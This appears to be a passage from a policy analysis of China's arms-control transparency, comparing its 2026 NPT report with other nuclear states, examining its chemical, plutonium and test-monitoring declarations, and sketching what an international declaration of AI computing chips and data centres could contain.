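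China also writes that it keeps its nuclear force at the minimum level its security requires. China alone decides what that level is, so a warhead count could not disprove the statement, however high it was.

In March 2026, the twelve countries of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked the five nuclear-weapon states to publish the number, type and status of their warheads, the number and types of their delivery vehicles, the weapons dismantled, and the amount of material produced for weapons (*Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference*, 2026). China's report contains none of these numbers, but it does cover the policy items the twelve countries listed, such as steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The twelve accept that governments may withhold information for reasons of national security, though presumably not everything on the list.

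### The five states side by side

The table uses China's 2026 report. For the contents of the other four states' reports, it uses Hartwell's comparison of the reports they filed for the 2022 conference. Hartwell works for BASIC, a British think tank, on a project that the British government paid for. Judgements that favour Britain therefore deserve some caution, but the reports are public.

The entries on British submarines come from NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, and those on questions and on France's delivery systems come from Hartwell and Spilman. The UK government shared its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) to collect comments and published the final version (2026) eleven months later. France had filed its report for the 2025 preparatory meeting, as Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* shows.

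| | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report for the 2026 conference | Posted 21 April 2026 | Filed for the spring 2025 meeting | Date not confirmed | Draft March 2025, final 26 February 2026 | Date not confirmed |
| Warheads | No figure | Upper limit | No total; cites treaty limits | Upper limit | Total |
| Delivery systems | Five missiles named, no numbers | Composition of arsenal declared in 2008 | Cites treaty limits | Trident missiles on four submarines | Cites treaty limits |
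| Material for weapons | No figure | Production halted, plants dismantled | Production halted; no current stock | Production halted; no figure | Stocks and surplus, with figures |
| Dismantlement | Closed sites, no weapons | Past cuts, few figures | Past cuts under treaties | Past cuts, no figures | Running totals |
| Questions about its report | Rejected proposals in 2023 | Yes, compulsory for all five | Rejected proposals in 2023 | Open to discussing it | Yes, if all five take part |

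China is the least open of the five on nearly every row, and Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) also found it the least open about its nuclear capabilities. Russia is the next least open. The United States discloses far more figures than the other four, while France has gone furthest in offering to answer questions. France presented its report at a public side event in 2022 and wants both governments and outside organisations to take part in such sessions.

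### Whether the others have become more secretive

Most of these entries date from 2022, and the other four states may be less open now. If so, it would be unfair to judge China by how open they used to be.

Britain had already begun to disclose less. In 2010 it said that it had fewer than 160 operational warheads and no more than 225 in all. Its 2021 defence review raised the planned ceiling from 180 warheads to 260 and stopped the publication of figures for operational warheads and deployed missiles. Britain now publishes a ceiling that is higher than its actual stock, which NTI estimates at about 225. However, it consulted others on its 2026 report and added an annex linking the report's contents to the 2010 action plan.

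The United States has disclosed the size of its stockpile intermittently. In 2010 the Obama administration released a figure of 5,113 warheads as of September 2009 and yearly figures back to 1962. The Biden administration published a total of 3,750 for September 2020 and issued another declaration in 2024. US disclosure therefore did not clearly decline between 2021 and 2024, but each release depended on the administration in office, and the last published total is getting old.

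France declared the composition of its arsenal in 2008 and later reported an upper limit on its size. It announced in early 2026 that it would start adding warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). Unless France publishes a new limit, the old one will soon be a poor guide to the size of its arsenal.

New START capped Russian and US long-range nuclear forces and required both countries to exchange data and accept inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia's 2022 NPT report relied on the treaty's limits instead of giving national totals, so Russia may now disclose almost as little as China does.

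Western governments have also grown less keen on being questioned. In 2024 Britain endorsed better reports and a discussion of them, but a year later it supported only further talks about setting aside time for such a discussion. The United States also softened its language over the same period. Both governments oppose benchmarks or deadlines for disarmament.

The gap in disclosure between China and the three Western states has therefore narrowed, mainly because the Western states now disclose less, but it is still wide. Britain's figures show that it plans to have no more than 260 warheads, whereas China's report would be consistent with 300 or with 1,000.

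### The case for keeping rivals guessing

China justifies its secrecy partly by pointing to its weakness relative to the United States and Russia. A country with few nuclear weapons has to worry that a stronger one could destroy them all in a surprise attack, and secrecy makes such an attack harder to plan.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles spread among 300 silos, and an attacker has 200 warheads, each certain to destroy the silo it hits. If the attacker knows which silos are loaded, it can destroy every missile and have 100 warheads to spare. If it doesn't know, it can hit only 200 of the 300 silos, and on average about 33 missiles survive. That may be enough to deter the attack.

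China's position also has some historical precedent. Hartwell and Spilman note that the United States and the Soviet Union shared very little in the first two decades of their nuclear rivalry and negotiated formal transparency only after their arsenals were nearly equal in the early 1970s. China could say that it is behaving as the weaker side usually does.

This argument justifies secrecy about locations much better than secrecy about totals. In the example, an attacker who knew that the country had 100 missiles would still not know which silos to aim at. Disclosing the total is more dangerous when it is very low. With only 20 missiles in the 300 silos, about seven would survive, and the attacker might hope to shoot those down. China complains at length in its report about Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme launched in 2025, so Chinese planners probably worry about how many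 missiles would get through.

But China no longer has a very small arsenal. NTI puts it at about 600 warheads, close to Zhang's figure for 2026. That makes it the third largest in the world, ahead of those of Britain and France, which have both published limits. Publishing a limit is less risky for Britain because its missiles are on submarines, which are hard to find even if the number of warheads is known. Even so, China could publish a rounded ceiling without revealing where its warheads are.

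China also defends itself by arguing that intentions matter more than numbers. Its report calls the no-first-use pledge "the most practical measure of transparency". The pledge does contain information, and other governments would have less to fear from China in a crisis if they believed it. China has repeated the pledge for decades, which makes it harder to drop quietly.

Nobody can verify that China intends to keep its no-first-use pledge, and a new leadership could quickly abandon it. Some physical facts would make the pledge more believable. NTI estimates that only about 24 of China's warheads are deployed and that the rest are in storage, which is consistent with a plan to strike only in retaliation. China could confirm this but doesn't. Its report does announce improvements in early warning and "rapid response", which could help China retaliate before incoming missiles land but would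 also be useful if it decided to strike first.

Secrecy hurts China too, because rivals who lack information tend to plan for the worst. The Arms Control Association reports that many people in the American nuclear weapons establishment are lobbying for a larger arsenal with China's build-up in mind. If China had published a ceiling on its arsenal, their opponents could have cited it, though it might not have silenced them.

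### Notice of missile tests

A ballistic missile test can look like the start of an attack, so governments often announce tests in advance. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of launches, and in 2020 extended the agreement for ten years. China's report mentions no such agreement with the United States. China still notified the United States, Russia and other countries when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

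In July 2026 China test-fired a ballistic missile from a submarine. The next month, the United States and other countries complained at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that recent tests in the Pacific had not followed "standard practices" on advance notice. According to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the complaint politically motivated and hypocritical. In the quoted remarks, he did not claim that China had given proper notice, which would have been the obvious answer if it had.

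China may have given notice to some countries and not others, or later than they expected. It may also have been more cautious about giving notice because advance warning of a submarine launch can help other navies find the submarine. Whatever happened in July, the 2024 notice is better evidence that China can warn others when it wants to than that it always will.

### Stations that listen for nuclear tests

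China has accepted monitoring equipment on its territory under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already uses sensors around the world to detect shock waves, very low-frequency sound and radioactive particles.

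China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. Its April report lists six of the stations as certified, meaning the treaty's staff have accepted that they meet the network's standards. The sixth, which detects low-frequency sound at Kunming, was certified in August 2025. Certification of two more, in Xi'an and Shanghai, began that October. Ten of the 11 stations are built, and China is still looking for a site in Beijing for the last one, three decades after it signed the treaty.

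A certified station is useful only if its data reach the outside world. In 2020 the US State Department complained that China had frequently blocked its stations from sending data to the network's data centre in Vienna. The organisation that runs the network replied that transmissions had been interrupted from 2018 but had been continuous since the end of August 2019. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest a lapse that China had corrected before the American complaint became public. The certifications since then are a modest point in China's favour.

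Data from the monitoring stations have not settled the larger American accusation that China carried out a banned nuclear test in 2020. China says it has kept to its moratorium on testing. Foreign inspectors could visit the suspected site if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so both are partly to blame for the lack of an answer.

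### How the 2026 conference ended

The review conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The main reason was a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme and was unrelated to reporting. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about the programme that Iran refused to accept.

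With the failure, members nonetheless lost the most promising change to the reports in years. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* describes a draft from the eve of the last day that gave each of the five a session at every review conference to discuss its report, with the UN's disarmament office collecting questions in advance. By midnight, the final draft had limited the sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the words "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary", according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026). The private format would probably have excluded independent experts.

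China shares the blame for this with the other four nuclear-weapon states. Flatoff and Kimball write that all five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, and many delegates attributed the late cuts to their lobbying. But only China, Russia and Iran had rejected the earlier proposals for such sessions in 2023.

On the last evening, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process, which included the sessions, as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). China's delegate argued that members could not take one part out of a package. That is a common position in negotiations, and the United States had just helped block the rest of the package. But the objection also meant that China would not have to answer questions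 about its report.

The commitments of 2000 and 2010 and the format of 2013 still stand. Members will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and their next review conference in 2031.

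## Whether China reports civil sites and withholds military ones

China declares well over a thousand chemical plants to the OPCW, but gives the other NPT members no figure for its warheads. Contrasts like this have led to the common claim that China declares its civil facilities fully and its military ones little or not at all. If that were true, an outsider could predict what China would declare just by knowing who uses each facility.

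The claim that China fully reports its civil sites and withholds its military ones could be wrong in two ways. China might omit civil facilities or materials that other states report, and it might properly declare some military ones. Outsiders also can't confirm that its civil reporting is complete. A fairer test is whether China provided what each regime required and whether anyone has shown that it left something out.

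### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Civil or military | Binding duty to declare? | Inspected? | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Civil | Yes | Yes | Declares about 1,400 sites a year, on time |
| Defence chemical laboratory | Military | Yes | Yes | Declares its work and plans each year, ahead of the deadline |
| Past chemical production | Military | Yes | Yes | Declared a dismantled programme in 1997; Washington accepted the account in 2011, with one doubt |
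| Safeguarded reactors | Civil | Only for facilities the IAEA selects | Yes, at those facilities | Offered 30 facilities, very probably without its fast reactors and reprocessing plants |
| Civil plutonium | Civil | No, voluntary | No | Reported for almost 20 years, then stopped after 2017 |
| Alleged past biological programme | Military, if it existed | No, political | No | Has never declared one |
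| Warheads | Military | No | No | Describes its policy but gives no numbers |

OPCW (2026) lists China among the states that declared their 2025 activities under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the deadline of 31 March 2026.

### Who uses the site, or what the law requires

A rival explanation is that China declares what a treaty obliges it to declare, and discloses much less where the duty is political or voluntary. This legal explanation and the civil–military rule agree on three of the seven cases. Both predict that China would declare its chemical plants, which are civil and covered by a binding duty, but not its warheads or alleged biological programme, which are military and covered by no binding duty to declare.

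The defence laboratory and the civil plutonium fit the legal explanation but not the civil–military rule. China declares the laboratory, which belongs to a military institute, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. It no longer reports its civil plutonium, which it had reported voluntarily.

The remaining two cases are less clear. China's past chemical production was military and China declared it, which supports the legal explanation, but the programme had already ended when it did. The reactors support the civil–military rule, because nothing obliged China to offer any of them. The legal explanation fits six cases and the civil–military rule fits four, if one ignores the civil nuclear plants that are probably missing from China's list. Seven cases are too few for this difference to prove much.

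The legal explanation also doesn't account for the timing. China was free to stop its plutonium reports because they were voluntary, but they were just as voluntary in 2016 as in 2018, so their legal status cannot explain why it stopped. The more likely reason is the plutonium industry that China was starting to build.

China also files some military reports that no treaty requires. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has reported its military spending to the UN every year since 2007, and China's State Council Information Office says it routinely reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which records international transfers of tanks, warships and other major weapons. Both explanations predict that China would not file these reports. But a budget total and a list of arms sales would not help an enemy much in a war, so China's choice of what to report probably also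 depends on how much harm disclosure could do.

The presence of inspectors best matches the pattern in the table. China made declarations in all four cases with inspectors, and in the other three it stopped or never started. But it is hard to tell which came first. Inspectors may keep China's declarations honest, or China may accept inspectors only where it is already willing to declare. The reactors seem to fit the second explanation, since China chose which ones to offer for inspection.

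### Whether the plutonium is civil only in name

Defenders of the civil–military rule can object that China's plutonium industry is really military. In *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues cite a US Department of Defense report that China described its CFR-600 fast reactor as a "national defense investment project" under the regulations for military nuclear facilities. They estimate that each of the two reactors at Xiapu could make 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year in its blanket, a layer of uranium around the core. That would be enough for 37 to 47 warheads at 3.5 kilograms each.

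China insists that the reactors are civil. Its 2018 agreement with Russia also bars it from using Russian nuclear materials, equipment and technology, or anything made with them, for "any military purpose" (Article 8.2, quoted in IPFM's *Russia to supply MOX fuel for China's CFR-600 reactor*, 2024). IPFM concludes that this covers the plutonium from both reactors.

Albright and his colleagues are less reassured, because the agreement refers only to the first reactor and they doubt that Russia would confront China over a violation while it depends on Chinese trade during its war in Ukraine. IPFM has the better legal argument if the second reactor uses technology that Russia supplied for the first. But only Russia could enforce the agreement, so that argument offers little reassurance if Russia is unwilling to do so.

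The dates are stronger evidence against the objection. China's first missing report was for the end of 2017, when construction of the first fast reactor had just begun. Any plutonium left unreported then would have come from the pilot reprocessing plant, which handles fuel from ordinary power reactors. Albright and colleagues themselves think China is unlikely to use this kind of plutonium in weapons, because it would affect the design and reliability of its warheads. The unreported plutonium need not be military, even if China is secretive about the whole industry because part of it has a military purpose.

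The objection also risks making the rule impossible to disprove and useless for prediction, because outsiders could call a material military whenever China stops reporting it. They have to classify the material before checking whether China still reports it. China itself called this plutonium civil until 2017, so they should classify it as civil.

Even if the plutonium were military, the legal explanation would still fit six cases in the table, because it predicts silence about a voluntary report whoever owns the material. The number that fit the civil–military rule would rise to five.

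### Whether the laboratory was too minor to hide

The other objection is that China declares its defence laboratory because it loses nothing by doing so. The convention allows such laboratories, and other states declare theirs too. If China had hidden its own, it would have risked being caught breaking a treaty for almost no military benefit.

This objection is largely right. The laboratory shows that China does not leave a site off a declaration merely because the army runs it, but not that China would declare a military site whose exposure would weaken its defences. Admitting to the old chemical weapons programme was harder, since it prompted questions from American officials for more than a decade, but by 1997 China had no military use for the programme.

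None of the seven cases involves both a binding duty to declare and a military secret that China is known to value today. The warheads are such a secret, but China has never accepted a duty to declare them. This gap is unlikely to be accidental, because states choose which treaties to join and help write their terms.

### Why states accept some inspections and refuse others

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would be too dangerous for the other, so no agreement is possible.

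Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that tries to find out. In any given period, the secret build-up succeeds with probability λ, and its success is then obvious to everyone. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. The chance of exposure is therefore

λ + τ(1 − λ).

The state will keep to the agreement if this chance, multiplied by what it would lose when the agreement collapsed, is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating. (The full model also gives less weight to the future.)

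Suppose λ is 10 per cent, the agreement is worth 10 to the state, and cheating is worth 5. If the rival has only satellites and spies and detects 20 per cent of attempts, the chance of exposure is 28 per cent. The expected loss is 2.8, so the state cheats. If the rival could detect 80 per cent, the chance would be 82 per cent and the expected loss 8.2, so the state would comply. Inspectors might raise detection that much, but they might also reveal targets for the rival's missiles.

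Coe and Vaynman's main modern example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. If China refused intrusive inspections, that would therefore not prove it was cheating.

This theory predicts most of the table well. China accepts inspectors at chemical plants, selected reactors and dismantled weapons factories, where they learn little that would help in a war, and it keeps its warheads secret. The plutonium is harder to explain, because a national total does not tell an attacker where anything is. But Coe and Vaynman point out that voluntary reports can let rivals draw unintended conclusions, and yearly plutonium figures would help rivals estimate how many warheads China could add. The theory explains the alleged biological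 programme less well. If the programme existed, China is probably silent to avoid admitting a violation, not to protect a current military secret.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign because they mostly sign undemanding ones. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals to budget cuts but makes no more mistakes than one in a rival district that kept its funding, probably because it plays easier pieces. Counting only the mistakes would wrongly suggest that rehearsals are useless.

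They measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Deeper treaties need stronger punishments. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut them by 5 per cent will hold if each country threatens to retaliate against cheating for two periods. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

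On this theory, China should comply best with undemanding duties and abandon a commitment once it becomes burdensome and nobody punishes the lapse. The plutonium reports fit this well. Reporting was easy while China had no civil plutonium, and became much harder once it had an industry it wanted to keep quiet about. China's Additional Protocol, which leaves out inspectors' visits, and its NPT reports, which have no compulsory figures, are also undemanding. The chemical declarations take far more work, but they may be less demanding than they look if China had already decided to give up chemical weapons.

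Downs and colleagues argued against scholars they call the managerial school, who attribute most violations to unclear rules, governments' limited capacity and changes in society or the economy. The managerial view fits the wrong product codes in chemical declarations, and perhaps the undeclared pharmaceutical factory where nitrogen mustard spilled, but it does not explain well why eight plutonium reports in a row are missing.

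### What scholars of China expected

Kent (2007) is more optimistic, and argues in *Beyond Compliance* that China's record since the 1970s shows the long-term effectiveness of the multilateral system. According to a review of the book, also titled *Beyond Compliance* (2008), she finds that China often went further than formal compliance, changing its attitudes and reforming its domestic institutions. If she is right, China should become more open the longer it takes part in a regime, and should sometimes do more than it has to. The free catalogue of 9,000 chemicals that China compiled for other states fits this well, but China also stopped filing plutonium reports after almost twenty years, which does not fit.

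Johnston offers a more specific mechanism in *Social States*, a study of Chinese diplomats in arms control and security forums from 1980 to 2000. He concludes that growing contact with foreigners led China to accept more limits on itself, because the diplomats copied others, responded to social pressure and were sometimes persuaded. If he is right, the Chinese institutions with the most foreign contact should be the most open. The Institute of Chemical Defence, which runs the declared laboratories and is approved to analyse samples for the OPCW, is a good example. But social pressure should also have made China reluctant to become the only nuclear-weapon state that doesn't report its civil plutonium.

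Both books appeared long before the plutonium reports stopped. They may describe a period when China was weaker and needed other countries' approval more. If so, their predictions have become less reliable as China has grown stronger.

*China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, a book on China's participation in arms control from 1985 to 2001, is closer to the legal explanation. It finds China's performance acceptable by international standards, though it did not always meet American expectations. The same distinction applies to the warheads and to the reactors missing from China's safeguards list. The United States would like to know more about both than any treaty requires China to disclose.

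*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) uses public sources to examine how Chinese officials and experts think about inspection. If official thinking guides decisions, China can be expected to disclose most where its leaders see little danger in doing so, whether the site is civil or military. In its November 2025 white paper, China insists that nuclear transparency be voluntary and take account of each country's security. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, interprets this as a refusal to reveal more about the capabilities and locations of China's nuclear forces. That position is consistent with China's silence about its warheads, and officials could cite it to end any voluntary report they come to regard as dangerous.

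Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces this caution to an old suspicion that arms control is a trick. In 1964 China called the previous year's partial nuclear test ban a "big fraud" meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Wu argues that this suspicion is why China puts the survival and secrecy of its nuclear weapons ahead of reassuring other countries.

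Rust reports that Wu also thinks China may become more willing to discuss reducing nuclear risks as it grows confident that its weapons would survive an attack. Of all these theories, Wu's most clearly predicts what could change. China's nuclear force has grown considerably, but its April 2026 report to the NPT members still gave no warhead figures, so there is little sign of the change yet.

### When one site serves both

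China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, makes it harder to classify sites as civil or military. Companies, universities and the armed forces are meant to share technology, laboratories, staff and technical standards, so that the military benefits from civil research and industry from military research. Private firms can compete for defence contracts, and military institutes can pass their inventions to companies.

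The policy does not make every Chinese company part of the army, and China's nuclear industry combined civil and military work long before the policy existed. The China National Nuclear Corporation, which runs enrichment plants that fuel power stations, grew out of the ministry that built China's first nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classifies China's enrichment and reprocessing plants as both civil and dual-use.

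A military site can also acquire a civil use. A reactor at Guangyuan, in Sichuan province, made plutonium for weapons until about 1990. Albright and colleagues found signs that China may have converted it to generate electricity and that it may have run during the past decade, though they stress that this is uncertain. They estimate that it could make 160 to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. If it does supply the grid, China could accurately describe it as either a power station or a military reactor.

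If a treaty required China to declare only "civil facilities", China could reasonably argue for omitting an enrichment plant that sells fuel to power stations for eleven months of the year and to the navy for one. The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly avoids this problem by basing declarations on what a factory makes and how much. A plant producing 450 tonnes of triethanolamine must be declared whether its customer is a detergent company or the army. This may be one reason the legal explanation predicts China's declarations better than the civil–military rule does.

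Treaties cannot always be written this way. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civil and military uses, and that governments want to restrict the military uses without losing the valuable civil uses. The more a treaty's rules depend on what a site is for, the more the treaty relies on the government's own description of the site.

### Where other nuclear-weapon states draw the line

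All five nuclear-weapon states keep inspectors away from most of their weapons material. IPFM estimates that about 140 tonnes of the world's separated plutonium is in weapons or available for them, including about 88 tonnes in Russia, 38 in the United States and 3 in China. None of the 501 kilograms of unused highly enriched uranium that Britain declares is under international safeguards, even though Britain declares it as civil. The United States can invoke its national security exclusion to keep the IAEA out of sensitive sites.

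China differs more from the other four in what it reports. They publish their civil plutonium stocks, and most of the plutonium the United States declares is still in weapon components. In 1997 Russia agreed to let Americans monitor about 15 tonnes of its weapon-grade plutonium, though IPFM thinks inspections are unlikely to be happening now. States can more easily be open about military material they no longer need, and China, with a small stock and a growing arsenal, has little or none to spare.

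Other governments have mixed civil and military nuclear work too. In the 1980s, according to Albright and colleagues, France tried to use civil breeder reactors to make plutonium for weapons, and the United States considered using a large power reactor for the same purpose but rejected the idea. IPFM reports that in June 2026 the British government asked Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, to help restore the country's supply of reactor fuel for defence. Urenco itself announced the request, whereas outsiders discovered China's third large reprocessing plant from satellite images and equipment tenders.

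## What a declaration of AI compute would have to contain

A treaty on AI could classify data centres by their number of chips rather than their purpose, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention classifies factories by what they make and how much. No such treaty existed in early December 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published by the American think tank IAPS, refers to international AI agreements only as something that "may become necessary". Researchers' proposals are therefore the only source for what a compute declaration would contain.

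### What researchers would have states report

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published one of the most detailed proposals, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They want to ban the largest training runs, so their reporting rules are probably stricter than a treaty with milder aims would need.

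The draft measures chips against the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would give a new technical body a register listing these chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

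States would also report any training run of 10²² or more total computing operations before it began. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Each report would include the code, the training data and an estimate of the operations needed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on the use of computing power. The draft treaty's register does not list owners, but a plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) could supply that information. Under that plan, chip producers, sellers and resellers would log every transfer, and each advanced chip could carry a unique digital ID.

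A treaty would also have to define the thing that states count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) distinguishes a cluster, a connected group of AI servers, from a data centre, which can host several clusters. Without such a definition, a declaration of "one data centre" would be as unclear as the "heavy water reactor" on China's safeguards list, which might mean one power unit or two.

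The size threshold for reporting matters even more. Two of the other proposals would start regulating chips at roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 100 kilowatts, about enough for 100. Many of these have no AI chips, though the totals have surely grown since. A low threshold could still give a compute inspectorate several times as many sites as the OPCW, which has about 5,500 declarable sites and struggles to pay for inspections.

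### An invented data centre

Suppose a company in Jiangsu has a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Its first entry in the register gives the address and 10,000 serial numbers. Over the next 90 days it installs 2,000 more chips and has 500 destroyed under supervision, so the next entry should show 11,500. The operator of a safeguarded reactor does the same calculation for its uranium. Chips are easier to account for because counting them involves no measurement error, so inspectors who find 11,498 know that two are missing.

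The register would not show what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours, so a company with that many could complete nearly 80 such runs between one register and the next without moving any chips.

Data centres differ most from chemical plants in how easily they can change use. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model by loading different software, whereas a factory that switches from detergent ingredients to a blister agent needs different feedstock and safety equipment, and sampling may find traces afterwards. The trained model is a file that the company can copy to another country in hours.

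Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that rules should ideally target dangerous AI itself, but they settle for large training runs because nobody understands the dangers well enough to define them. To check a report of such a run, inspectors could repeat some of the declared work and compare the results, or measure the site's power use and network traffic. Companies will not want foreign inspectors to see their code. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, that could run the checks without exposing private data. Both the hardware and the trusted data centre would have to be built first.

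| Item in the declaration | Nearest counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Nuclear material accounts | Chips allow an exact count, but they move easily and soon become obsolete |
| Location and power supply of data centres | Chemical plant declarations | Satellites can pick out large data centres, but small ones look like ordinary buildings |
| Owners and users | Owner's name on the plant declaration | A user can rent chips from another country |
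| Large training runs | Chemical production figures | New software can change a chip's use at once |
| Deliveries, moves and scrapping | Nuclear inventory changes and chemical trade reports | Computing power can cross a border while the chips stay put |

Obsolescence also makes gaps in reporting more serious. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so China's figure for the end of 2016 still gives a rough idea of how little it started with. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a ten-year-old chip register would be almost no help in estimating what a country could train today.

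A declaration does not have to be public. Scher and colleagues point out that under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. China could tell other governments where its data centres are in the same way, without publishing their locations.

### What others could check for themselves

Satellite images rarely show whether a chemical plant has to be declared, but large data centres are easier to identify. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. They cite a satellite image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

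These limits come from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the study covered sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 chips and perhaps, with difficulty, one with 100,000. Other governments would have a good chance of noticing if China left a very large data centre off its declaration, but a much poorer chance of finding 200 small ones.

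Sales records offer a second check. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. This works because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their main components. It will work less well for China as it makes more of its own chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips that the US government allows them to buy, because China was building its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

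### What China already counts

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also handles the country's chemical weapons declarations, publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power" (capacity suited to AI). At the end of September 2026 the total was 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146 per cent in a year (Zhou and Zhao 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, a fast and fairly imprecise kind common in AI, the total equals the capacity of about 2.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

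The National Data Administration, which is under China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also publishes totals. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, gives the administration's figure for the end of 2025. The figures for June and July 2026 come from *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, and the 2024 figure comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

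| Date | AI computing power, EFLOPS | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| End of July 2026 | About 2,450 | National Data Administration |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry |

The first two rows cannot be in the same unit, because China did not multiply its AI computing power by almost 18 in a year. The ministry's growth rate for June 2026 implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025, still almost nine times the figure from six months earlier. Officials most likely switched to counting less precise operations, which chips perform faster. The two agencies may also count differently, since their figures taken together show a rise of about 265 EFLOPS in July 2026 but only about 140 over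 the next two months.

The choice of unit has already caused confusion abroad. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the March total with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Top500 measures speed on more demanding calculations, and by that standard China's 1,882 EFLOPS would be between 120 and 230. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the ranking lists individual supercomputers rather than a country's entire stock of AI chips.

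The Top500 is also a small parallel to the plutonium reports. Chinese institutions once submitted details of their machines enthusiastically, according to Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking. He said in 2023 that China had stopped doing so for its most advanced machines amid political tensions and American export controls. Participation was voluntary, and an entry could have helped Washington judge how well the controls were working.

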